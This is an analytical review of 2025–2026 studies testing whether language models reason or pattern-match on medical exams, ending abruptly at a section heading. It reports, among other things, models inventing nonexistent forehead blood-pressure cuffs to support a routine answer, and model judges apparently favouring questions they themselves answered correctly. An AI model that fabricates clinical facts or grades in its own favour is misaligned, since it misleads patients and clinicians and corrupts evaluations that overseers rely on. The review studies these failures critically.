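The article's text assigns the drops of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to the wrong models. This report uses the drops in the article's table, which match the scores before and after. The article's confidence intervals are also odd, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74, as if the calculation had used 74 questions instead of 68. The interval for DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell by six questions, runs from about 3 to 19 points, so the size of its drop is quite uncertain.

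Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that a system whose score falls from 80% to 42% when a pattern changes would be unreliable in a clinic. The Decoder covered the study under a blunter headline, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, but noted that newer reasoning models might do better.

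The 32 questions that dropped out show a difficulty with the method. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, and deleting that step may make the second best a correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give an example from biology. A question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind, and the answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns examiners against "None of the above" for this reason when a question calls for judgement and the options are not absolutely true or false. Many treatment questions are of this kind. In the Stanford experiment, the validity of the altered questions depended on one clinician's opinion.

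### How much partial knowledge could explain

A student who isn't sure of an answer can often rule out some of the options. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions. It narrows each of the others down to the right option and one wrong one, and picks between them at random. Its score on the original questions is

S = k + (1 − k)/2

The altered questions no longer include the right option. If the model then always picks the wrong option that it couldn't rule out, it scores only *k*, which equals 2S − 1. Its score therefore drops by S − (2S − 1), or 1 − S, which is its error rate on the original questions.

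DeepSeek-R1 got 7.35% of the original questions wrong and lost 8.82 points, so partial knowledge could explain nearly all of its drop. Llama got 19.12% of them wrong and lost 38.24 points, so partial knowledge could explain half of its drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash made as few errors as DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions but lost 33.82 points, and most of that drop must have another cause.

The calculation assumes that a model chooses the best of the options it is given, and other evidence supports this. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored over 90% when choosing between the right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and their accuracy fell with each wrong answer added. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency* (2026) examined the reasons models gave for rejecting options in the Spanish exam for specialist training. The small model Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong option for a wrong reason in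 38% of its correct answers, compared with 13% to 19% for three larger models. These rates are somewhat too high because the model that graded the reasons sometimes misread options with negative wording. Such a mistake doesn't change the answer to an ordinary question as long as the right option still looks best, but it can decide the answer when that option is removed.

### Students also find the option harder

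The Stanford experiment had no human test-takers, but educational researchers have studied "None of the above" for decades. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and others in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when this option was the correct answer. The students lost about 20 points, while the six models lost an average of 27. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost less than the students. The comparison is only rough because the students took a different test, but people who can reason can clearly also lose points under this change.

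Most other studies also find that "none of the above" makes questions harder. Klapproth, in *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, gave 128 students three versions of a test and found that the option made it harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reaches the same result from a mathematical model of test-taking, and describes it as consistent with virtually all published findings. The size of the effect is less certain. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence* describes a large study of 20 college-level tests in which questions with the option were only slightly harder than the rest. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a guide to flawed exam questions, lists the option among the features that can stop well-prepared students from showing what they know.

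Small changes in wording affect people's reasoning too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday cause and effect. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher than the people, but seemingly arbitrary changes in context and framing shifted the accuracy of both groups. Such shifts alone therefore don't show that a model cannot reason, because people's accuracy shifts too.

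### Models may avoid the option

Tam and colleagues ran the substitution on 28 models with MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The researchers also ran a control that the Stanford experiment lacked, replacing one of the wrong options with "None of the above". Scores then stayed close to the originals, so the phrase evidently causes trouble only when the models have to choose it.

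Accuracy fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. In mathematics a model can calculate the answer before it looks at the options, and if the result isn't there, "None of the above" is the obvious choice. In business ethics it has to judge how good each option is, and one will usually look better than the others. Clinical management is probably closer to business ethics in this respect.

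Accuracy also depended on the wording of the correct option, even though the knowledge and inference required were the same. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 32.3% of the altered questions correctly when that option read "None of the above", but only 13.4% when it read "Answer not found".

Tam and colleagues more directly separated a model's ability from its tendency to avoid "None of the above". They trained a Llama model on examples in which that option was sometimes right. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where the option was correct and barely changed on ordinary questions (63.2% to 63.6%), but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where the option was wrong. The model had mostly learned to choose "None of the above" more often. Much of its original drop in score therefore came from avoiding the option, and is weak evidence about whether it could follow the argument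 in the question.

### The same substitution in models of 2026

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, repeated the substitution with 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The strongest of them, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 89.0% to 57.0% on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates and from 88.3% to 52.8% on the Polish version. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model from the same 2026 series, fell from 85.6% to 44.7% in English. At least some 2026 models therefore still show a large drop.

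The conditions were harsher than in the Stanford experiment because the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any steps. The results therefore don't show what Qwen3.5 can do when it reasons at length. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It scored similarly on the original questions (80.9% at Stanford and 82.6% on the English version of the Polish exam), but on the altered ones it scored 42.7% with a chain of thought and 14.1% with a single letter. The exams differ, so the missing steps may not explain the whole gap.

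Lasik and colleagues also selected the questions with automatic text filters, and no clinician confirmed that "None of the answers is correct" was the right choice. If about a third of the altered questions had another defensible answer, as in the Stanford sample, even a test-taker who made no medical errors could score only about 68%. Qwen3.5-122B's 57% would look much better against that maximum than against 100%.

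A score on altered questions can overstate a model's medical knowledge as well as understate it. When the questions changed, the score of one small medical model, MediPhi, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish graduate exam. The researchers attribute the gain to a tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct". In English, where MediPhi lacked this tendency, its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

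The Polish study left out the leading commercial models, some of which remain sensitive to another kind of change. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models, and found that one type of misleading context cut mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%.

### Looking for memorised questions

If contamination caused these drops, the models should show traces of the exam questions. Lasik and colleagues tested six models with a quiz designed to detect whether a model has seen a text before, using the Polish graduate exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The estimated share of contaminated questions ranged from 3% to 27% and was not consistently lower for the newest edition. Llama 3.3, which Bedi and colleagues were already using in spring 2025, cannot have seen an exam from 2026, yet its estimated contamination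 was 13.5% to 18% for that edition, compared with 17.5% to 18% for 2015. Most of what the quiz measured was therefore probably noise. Lasik and colleagues conclude that contamination was limited and doesn't match the drops.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether language models had memorised questions from MedQA and two other exam collections. Their main comparison, run in September 2026, covered a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. Each model saw only a question's four answer options and had to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%.

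These figures are weaker evidence of contamination than they look, because a distinctive set of options often gives away the topic. In a follow-up check, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the successful reconstructions. Both judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory of the question could have supplied. This check was weak because the reconstruction instructions had told the models not to invent patient details. In a stricter check, the models had to complete a question from its first half, with or without the name of the collection. The name should have helped if they had memorised the text, but the overlap with the true second half was practically the same in both cases, at 22.4 and 22.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

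The models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on those they could not. Most questions were in the second group, so the average across all questions was 82.3%. Even if the whole difference between the groups came from memory, it would have raised the overall average by only 1.3 points. This estimate might miss some of the effect of memory, because a model might remember an answer without being able to reproduce its question. But easier questions are also likely to be easier to reconstruct, which would make the true effect smaller.

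Familiarity with the questions doesn't seem to explain the advantage of larger models either. On the three exam collections, the larger model from each developer scored 10.1 points higher than the smaller one. The larger model was on average 6.5 points worse than usual at reconstructing the questions that only it answered correctly.

For medical questions about images, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) also reports no evidence of contamination in an audit of four models on three benchmarks. Such audits can't rule out contamination, because developers rarely disclose their training data, but they make it an unlikely explanation for drops of 30 points or more.

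### Removing the options altogether

Nananukul and Kejriwal also withheld the options and asked for an answer in free text. This removes the familiar wording without requiring the model to choose "None of the above". Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model in this format, fell from 94.7% to 76.5% on MedQA. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. The researchers infer that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill in using the options.

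That is likely, but the drop overstates it. Some questions make no sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a type of molar, and many statements about that tooth are true. The models may also have reasoned less. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question with the options and about 530 without them, counting the prompt. Other models also used fewer tokens, partly because prompts without options are shorter, but none changed as much.

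In both forms of the test, models score lower when they are no longer shown the right answer. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, as in the paired probes of Jullien and colleagues. Patients who ask a chatbot for advice don't supply a list of options, so the lower free-text scores are more relevant to that use, whether or not they are evidence of memorisation.

### Questions that provoke a familiar mistake

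Even if a model has not memorised a particular question, it may have learned that certain findings usually go with a certain answer. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar solution the *Einstellung effect*. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people who had practised a long method of measuring out water with jars kept using it on problems that had a much shorter solution. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke the same effect in models.

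Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer. Others seem to call for a routine diagnosis or treatment but omit something a doctor would need to know first. Seeking more information is an answer option in 53% of all the questions. In other questions, a laboratory value is close to a well-known cutoff that doesn't apply in the patient's circumstances. A question stayed in the collection only if at least two of three physicians voted that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

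One item describes a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Medical texts often mention such drugs together with bleeding in the brain, so a model will tend to associate the two. The researchers argue that a model can rule out a brain bleed in this patient by simple logic. In a printed answer about a patient without a brain, GPT-4o gave an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a reason to suspect bleeding inside the skull, although such a patient could not be expected to have a normal EEG. The patient was also lethargic, but the question didn't say for how long, so the right choice was to ask for more history before starting treatment.

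The item is not entirely clear-cut, because people born without the main part of the brain usually still have a brainstem and blood vessels inside the skull, and those vessels can bleed. GPT-4o's inference from the EEG was still poor, because the missing part of the brain already explained the finding.

Some model errors on mARC-QA are errors of knowledge rather than reasoning. In an item about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave answers stating that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead. No such cuffs exist. The models may have generated this claim to support the usual response to a doubtful reading, which is to measure again.

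Five physicians averaged 66% on the collection. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. Most others scored below 50%, and several were near or below 20%, which the researchers give as chance level. Three medical models scored close to zero because their answers went off topic, so their scores reflect a failure to follow the format more than a fixation on familiar answers.

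These scores can't show a drop like the one in the Stanford experiment, because the questions have no ordinary versions for comparison. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote the questions to be difficult for models, so the gap between models and physicians doesn't measure how the two compare in everyday practice. They acknowledge that the physicians' review established only that the questions were reasonable, not that they measure the Einstellung effect.

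On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, about the same as on the rest. It should have done worse on them if the questions were hard for the model and the physicians for the same reasons, so the model seems to have some difficulties that the physicians didn't.

### What the overconfidence result measures

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues also report that the models were overconfident. They asked each model every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. They then calculated the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that gives the same wrong answer all 15 times therefore gets the worst possible score, 1, for that question. Even the four best models were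 more consistent than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were worse.

This means users can't reliably check the advice by repeating a question. The result is weaker evidence of how sure a model is of its answer, because the researchers set the randomness in word choice to zero where possible, and changing an age by a few days barely alters the text. Most answers would agree under those conditions. A model that is highly consistent but right half the time will look overconfident on this measure, so the result partly reflects low accuracy.

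### Pairs of cases with different diagnoses

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, test for the Einstellung effect with matched cases, which mARC-QA lacks. They built 5,383 pairs, each with a control case and a "trap" case, from a public collection of patient data that covers 49 diseases. The trap case keeps most of the patient's story but changes the findings that distinguish one disease from another, which changes the correct diagnosis. The model has to name a disease and never needs to choose an unusual option such as "None of the above".

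The main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is the share of correctly diagnosed controls for which the model repeated the same diagnosis on the paired trap. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the controls correctly. In those pairs, it repeated the control's diagnosis on the trap 51.9% of the time, switched to the correct new one only about 29% of the time, and named another disease in the rest. The trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the problem was still common in the leading models of late 2025.

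A high trap rate shows that a model failed to use the changed findings, but not why. It may have overlooked them, or it may not have known which disease they indicate, which would be a knowledge error. Both are more likely because the researchers kept only cases in which the original data gave the two leading diagnoses probabilities within half a percentage point of each other. A model that couldn't tell the two diseases apart would often get the control right by luck and then give the same answer on the trap. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% valid, but no physicians took the test.

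The way the researchers checked the traps suggests that missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each trap really pointed to the new diagnosis, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the models agreed that it did. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore approved each trap. When these two models took the test, they repeated the old diagnosis in more than half of the pairs whose controls they had solved. In many of these cases, they could probably recognise the new diagnosis when someone proposed it, but they did not reach it from the patient's story alone.

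## Recall questions compared with reasoning questions

Researchers can also sort unaltered exam questions by whether they test recall or reasoning. Recall questions require only a fact, such as which gene regulates the hardening of dentine. Reasoning questions describe a patient and require a diagnosis or treatment. A lower score on the patient cases would suggest a knowledge–reasoning gap. Researchers can sort thousands of existing questions this way, whereas paired probes have to be written for every item. But the two groups of questions cover different material, so a lower score on the cases could also result from rarer facts or longer text.

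### A classifier for 12,609 questions

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in 11 biomedical collections into "knowledge-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" ones. To do this, they trained a small language model as a classifier on MedXpertQA, a very hard collection in which experts had already labelled each question as one or the other. On 100 held-out questions, half of each type, the classifier agreed with the expert labels 81% of the time. Another medical expert agreed with them 79% of the time, so the classifier is about as reliable as a person at a task on which experts often disagree.

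It labelled 32.8% of all questions as reasoning-heavy. The share was 97.7% in MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for exam preparation, and 65.4% in MedQA, but only 8.5% in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. The overall share depends heavily on which collections the researchers included. It would be 45% without MedMCQA, which supplies a third of the questions.

Every model scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge-heavy ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, got 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions right and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones. GPT-4o scored 73.0% and 58.5%, and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 77.0% and 68.9%. Thapa and colleagues suggest that progress on these benchmarks has come mostly from better recall rather than better reasoning. Similarly, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored models'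 knowledge and reasoning separately and found that accuracy on most medical benchmarks was more closely related to knowledge than to reasoning.

Random labelling mistakes can't have produced the gap, because they move each group's average towards the other's. If 19% of the questions in each group belonged in the other, the measured gap would be 62% of the true one. Systematic differences between the groups are a more serious problem.

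### How much of the gap comes from the mix of exams

MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and its questions are hard in both groups. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 37.5% of the knowledge-heavy questions in MedXpertQA, compared with 93.2% of those in MedQA. A model would therefore score lower on the reasoning-heavy group even if the need for reasoning added no difficulty.

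The scores for individual collections allow an estimate of this effect. If DeepSeek-R1 had done as well on the reasoning-heavy questions in each collection as on the knowledge-heavy ones, it would have scored 65.8% on all reasoning-heavy questions. It actually scored 64.3% on them and 75.3% on the knowledge-heavy questions, so the mix of exams can account for about 9.5 points of its 11-point gap. By the same calculation, the mix can account for 63% of the gap for the open model Qwen3-235B, 71% for GPT-4o and 97% for another open model, QwQ-32B. These estimates are rough, partly because MedBullets has only seven knowledge-heavy questions, but they leave a much smaller gap for reasoning to explain than the headline figures do.

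The strongest models of 2026 do better on cases than on isolated facts. In the September 2026 test by Nananukul and Kejriwal, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.1% on MedBullets, which tests cases, and 83.8% on MedMCQA, which tests isolated facts. Four of the other five larger models also scored higher on MedBullets, and Llama 4 Maverick scored about the same on both. Three of the six smaller models did worse on the cases. These results show that models don't always score lower on cases, but they don't show that the leading models reason better than they recall facts, because the two exams differ in difficulty as well as in type.

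### Longer questions and harder questions

Reasoning-heavy questions are also much longer. Thapa and colleagues found that a simple formula based only on word count classified 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A long vignette contains more details that a model can miss, some of them irrelevant. Picking out the relevant details is part of clinical reasoning, but losing track of a detail in a long text is a different problem from drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

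Results differ when questions are sorted in other ways. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) sorts them by stage of the US licensing exam, treating Step 1 as a test of knowledge and Steps 2 and 3 as tests of reasoning. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* sorted 1,041 questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks, with remembering as the lowest level. GPT-4o scored 87.2% on the lower-order questions and 84.7% on the higher-order ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

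Reasoning questions may simply be harder for everyone. *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, a study of exams in traditional Chinese medicine, notes that a question's difficulty is separate from the type of thinking it requires, although harder questions in its data tended to require higher-level thinking. Students' results are an imperfect guide to which questions are difficult for models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, all four models did better on Japanese national exam questions that most students had answered correctly than on those that fewer had, but three still scored above 90% on the difficult ones. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* found no meaningful correlation between students' and models' results on an orthopaedics exam. The best check is to have people answer the same questions and see whether their scores drop as much as the models'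 do between recall and reasoning. Thapa and colleagues had no such comparison group.

### A planted wrong answer

Thapa and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a wrong initial guess. They wrote the start of each model's answer, using a sentence such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option and an expression of doubt, and let the model continue. They used three versions of the sentence and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the planted guess.

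| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason | 54.9 → 28.1 | 41.2 → 16.8 | 50.4 → 24.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, worked examples only | 56.6 → 37.4 | 42.1 → 22.6 | 51.9 → 32.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9 → 50.1 | 44.8 → 35.3 | 52.9 → 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 → 68.0 | 58.5 → 55.0 | 68.2 → 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 → 72.1 | 64.3 → 59.7 | 71.7 → 68.0 |
| o4-mini | 77.0 → 76.9 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 74.4 → 74.3 |

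MedReason, a small medical model that the researchers retrained using its published data, lost more than half its score, while o4-mini lost almost nothing. HuatuoGPT-o1 lost much less of its score when trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and its developers reward the correct ones, than when trained on worked examples alone.

The researchers conclude that scores fell more on reasoning-heavy questions. Most of the models did lose a larger share of their original score on these questions. MedReason, for example, lost 59% of its reasoning score and 49% of its knowledge score. In percentage points, however, it lost slightly more on the knowledge-heavy questions (26.8 against 24.4), and GPT-4o lost more on them by either measure. The test is better evidence that some models follow a suggestion than that their reasoning is especially fragile.

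The guess also differs from a diagnosis suggested by a patient because it appears in the model's own answer. The model then continues a text in which it seems to have already chosen that option. Ashrafi and Daneshjou saw a similar effect when they attributed a false conclusion to GPT-4o.

### What training on false starts changed

Thapa and colleagues used these findings to train two models, BioMed-R1-8B and BioMed-R1-32B, starting from general-purpose models by Meta and Alibaba. They first trained the models on about 23,000 medical questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In a quarter of these examples, the reasoning began with a planted wrong answer and then corrected it. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 7,600 difficult, reasoning-heavy questions.

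BioMed-R1-8B's score fell only 2.2 points, from 58.6% on ordinary questions to 56.4% with a planted wrong answer. The drop seems to have been small mostly because of the false starts in its training. A Llama model trained on the same 23,000 questions without false starts fell from 56.1% to 45.3%, while one trained with them fell only from 56.6% to 53.8%.

The models may have learned to avoid whatever option follows a planted sentence, rather than to correct themselves. This could work on the test because one of the planted sentences there was almost identical to one in the training data, and the planted option was always wrong in both. The study didn't check for this by planting the correct answer in some of the test questions.

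The gap between the two kinds of question also remained after training. BioMed-R1-8B scored 63.3% on knowledge-heavy questions and 49.2% on reasoning-heavy ones. The type of question used for reinforcement learning made little difference to the reasoning score. Of two otherwise identical models, the one trained on difficult reasoning-heavy questions scored 49.0% on reasoning, and the one trained on difficult knowledge-heavy questions scored 48.7%. If the labels separated two distinct skills, one would expect a larger difference.

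### French exams with and without answer options

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) sorts 32,603 questions from French medical exams into "understanding" and "reasoning". GPT-4o assigned the labels, and a manual check of 858 of them found 8.4% clearly wrong. Some questions have one correct option, some have several, and others require a short written answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the written answers by comparing them with the official ones.

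The 14 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored on average 5.1 points lower on reasoning questions. The next table shows how far each model's reasoning score fell below its understanding score, first for an ordinary model and then for a reasoning model. A negative number means the model did better on the reasoning questions.

| Models compared | One correct option | Several correct options | Written answer |
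|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 10.4 → 4.1 | 9.1 → 5.8 | 13.7 → 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 → 5.3 | 9.8 → 7.2 | 13.0 → 9.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 8.3 → −3.2 | 10.4 → −2.8 | 9.6 → 11.9 |
| Average of all models | 5.5 → 2.2 | 5.6 → 2.0 | 7.8 → 7.3 |

On average, the reasoning models had a much smaller gap on multiple-choice questions but almost the same gap on written answers. These averages are a poor summary, partly because some models got too few questions right to have a large gap. Four of the seven reasoning models were small, and three of those scored below random guessing on questions with one correct option, often because they reached the output length limit before answering. The strongest models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, also narrowed the gap on written answers, though it remained wide.

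The larger gap on written answers may partly come from how Bazoge selected the questions. For the multiple-choice tests, he removed every question that at least one of three small models could answer, which would have taken out many easy factual questions. He didn't filter the written questions this way. The written reasoning questions were also longer and nearly always came with a patient case, while almost half of the written understanding questions had none. Without human scores, one can't tell how much harder these cases are for doctors.

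### The same prenatal exam for models and physicians

In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and newer models the same 125 questions from the exam that Chinese doctors must pass to carry out prenatal ultrasound screening. The physicians included a chief physician with more than 15 years' experience in the field and an attending physician with five to eight. In March and April 2026, ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and xAI's Grok-4 answered each question once, without being told to reason step by step. The table gives the number of correct answers.

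| Question type | Attending physician | Chief physician | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (21) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Matching (16) | 15 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Several correct options (21) | 17 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Vignettes (20) | 13 | 19 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Linked questions on one case (47) | 36 | 44 | 42 | 43 | 45 |
| Total (125) | 100 | 112 | 105 | 107 | 106 |

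The models scored at least 90% on factual recall but between 60% and 70% on the vignettes, and Guo and colleagues call them "knowledge giants, clinical apprentices". The attending physician's score fell almost as far, from 90% to 65%, and only the chief physician did better on the vignettes than on the facts. The models' drop therefore looks much like that of a qualified doctor with several years' experience, though they fall short of a senior specialist.

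All three models got at least 89% of the linked questions right, which doesn't fit a general weakness in reasoning. These questions follow one patient through several steps, adding information each time. Guo and colleagues suggest that the steps guide the model, whereas a vignette presents everything at once and the model has to select the relevant details. This is plausible and would explain why advice might go wrong when a patient tells a long, disorganised story, but the study can't confirm it because the vignettes and linked questions also covered different cases.

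With 20 vignettes, each question is worth five percentage points. The article describes the chief physician's lead over every other test-taker as statistically significant, but the lead over Grok-4 can't be significant under the exact form of the test. Even if the chief physician solved every vignette that Grok-4 solved and five more, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 6.25% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. With only one physician at each level, the difference between them may be due as much to the individuals as to their experience.

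### New questions written by the models themselves

To avoid contamination, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models write the questions for their benchmark, MedEvalArena. Six leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking) each wrote very difficult questions in the style of medical specialist exams. All six then judged the questions, and a question stayed in if at least four models found it logically sound and medically acceptable. The final benchmark has 300 questions, 50 from each model. A search of more than 200,000 public questions and documents found no close matches.

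All six models then took the whole exam and scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, differences small enough to be due to chance. The models differed far more in how well they wrote questions. The panel accepted 94.8% of GPT-5.1's questions but only 46.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Prem and colleagues argue that writing questions may be a better test of reasoning than answering them, because the writer has to supply enough detail to make exactly one answer defensible.

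Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right, while the six models together got 94.4%. The study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The two figures also combine individual answers differently. The researchers counted the models as correct on a question if at least three of the six were. They gave 60 of the questions to two physicians each, with a third deciding when the two disagreed, and the physicians got 91.7% of these right. Only one physician answered each of the other 30 questions, and 73.3% of those answers were right. A single doctor may therefore have done considerably worse than a single model, although 30 questions are too few to be sure. The physicians were internists, surgeons and a neurologist, while the exam covered 31 specialties.

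The selection of questions may have favoured the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was 32.6 percentage points more likely to give the top mark for medical accuracy to questions it had answered correctly, and three other models showed the same tendency. Questions that the models answered incorrectly were therefore probably less likely to be kept. An independent check of the 90 questions was reassuring, however. The physicians flagged 17 as possibly wrong or illogical, but another physician upheld the original answer to all 17.

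MedEvalArena shows that models can reach roughly the level of physicians on new, difficult exam questions, which they cannot have memorised word for word. It can't measure the gap between recall and reasoning because it doesn't divide its questions into those two types.

### Clinical cases in five stages

In practice, a doctor starts with a complaint and has to decide what to look for. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case revealed information gradually, and at each stage a model had to select all the correct options from a list. The questions covered the *differential diagnosis* (the conditions that could explain the findings so far), the choice of tests, the final diagnosis, treatment, and other aspects of the case. Medical students marked the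 answers.

The 21 models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

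These failure rates count every answer that was not completely correct as a failure. A model that chose five of six appropriate conditions failed, as did one that chose all six and added a seventh. With partial credit, overall accuracy across the stages was between 0.81 and 0.90. Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*, a physician's commentary on the study, puts accuracy on the differential diagnosis at about 75%.

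A model can have an accuracy of 75% and still fail more than 80% of questions. If a question has six options and the model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, it gets all six right about 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails the other 82%. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so there are fewer ways to lose the point. Some of the difference between the stages therefore comes from the marking. In Rao and colleagues' analysis with partial credit, scores for the differential diagnosis are still 21 points below those for the final diagnosis, but only 8 points below those for the choice of tests.

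The contrast looks starker in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, in which the hospital group Mass General Brigham announced the study. It reports that models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The first figure appears to allow partial credit, while the second does not.

The failure rates also can't show that the models settled on an answer too early. A model that selected too many conditions would fail just as often as one that selected too few. Distinguishing premature certainty from excessive caution would require separate counts of the conditions that models missed and those they wrongly included.

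### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues summarise each model's results in a score called PrIME-LLM, which they designed to reward balanced performance. They plot the five stage accuracies on the axes of a radar chart, connect the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, in order around the chart, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

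A model with the same accuracy *a* at every stage scores *a*². The scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than in ordinary accuracy. Squaring alone would produce most of this widening, since it turns values of 0.81 and 0.90 into 0.66 and 0.81. The score and ordinary accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The PrIME-LLM score falls only slightly when performance is uneven. A model with perfect accuracy at four stages and 0.5 at the fifth averages 0.9 and scores 0.80, while one with 0.9 at every stage scores 0.81. The score also depends on the order of the axes, because two weak stages reduce it more if they are not next to each other on the chart. The accuracies for the separate stages are therefore more informative than the combined score.

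The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so several of the newer models probably performed below their best. Even so, the models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. The cases were publicly available and may have been in the models' training data. No doctors answered the same questions, and Rao and colleagues note that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians.

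### Differential diagnosis in real patients

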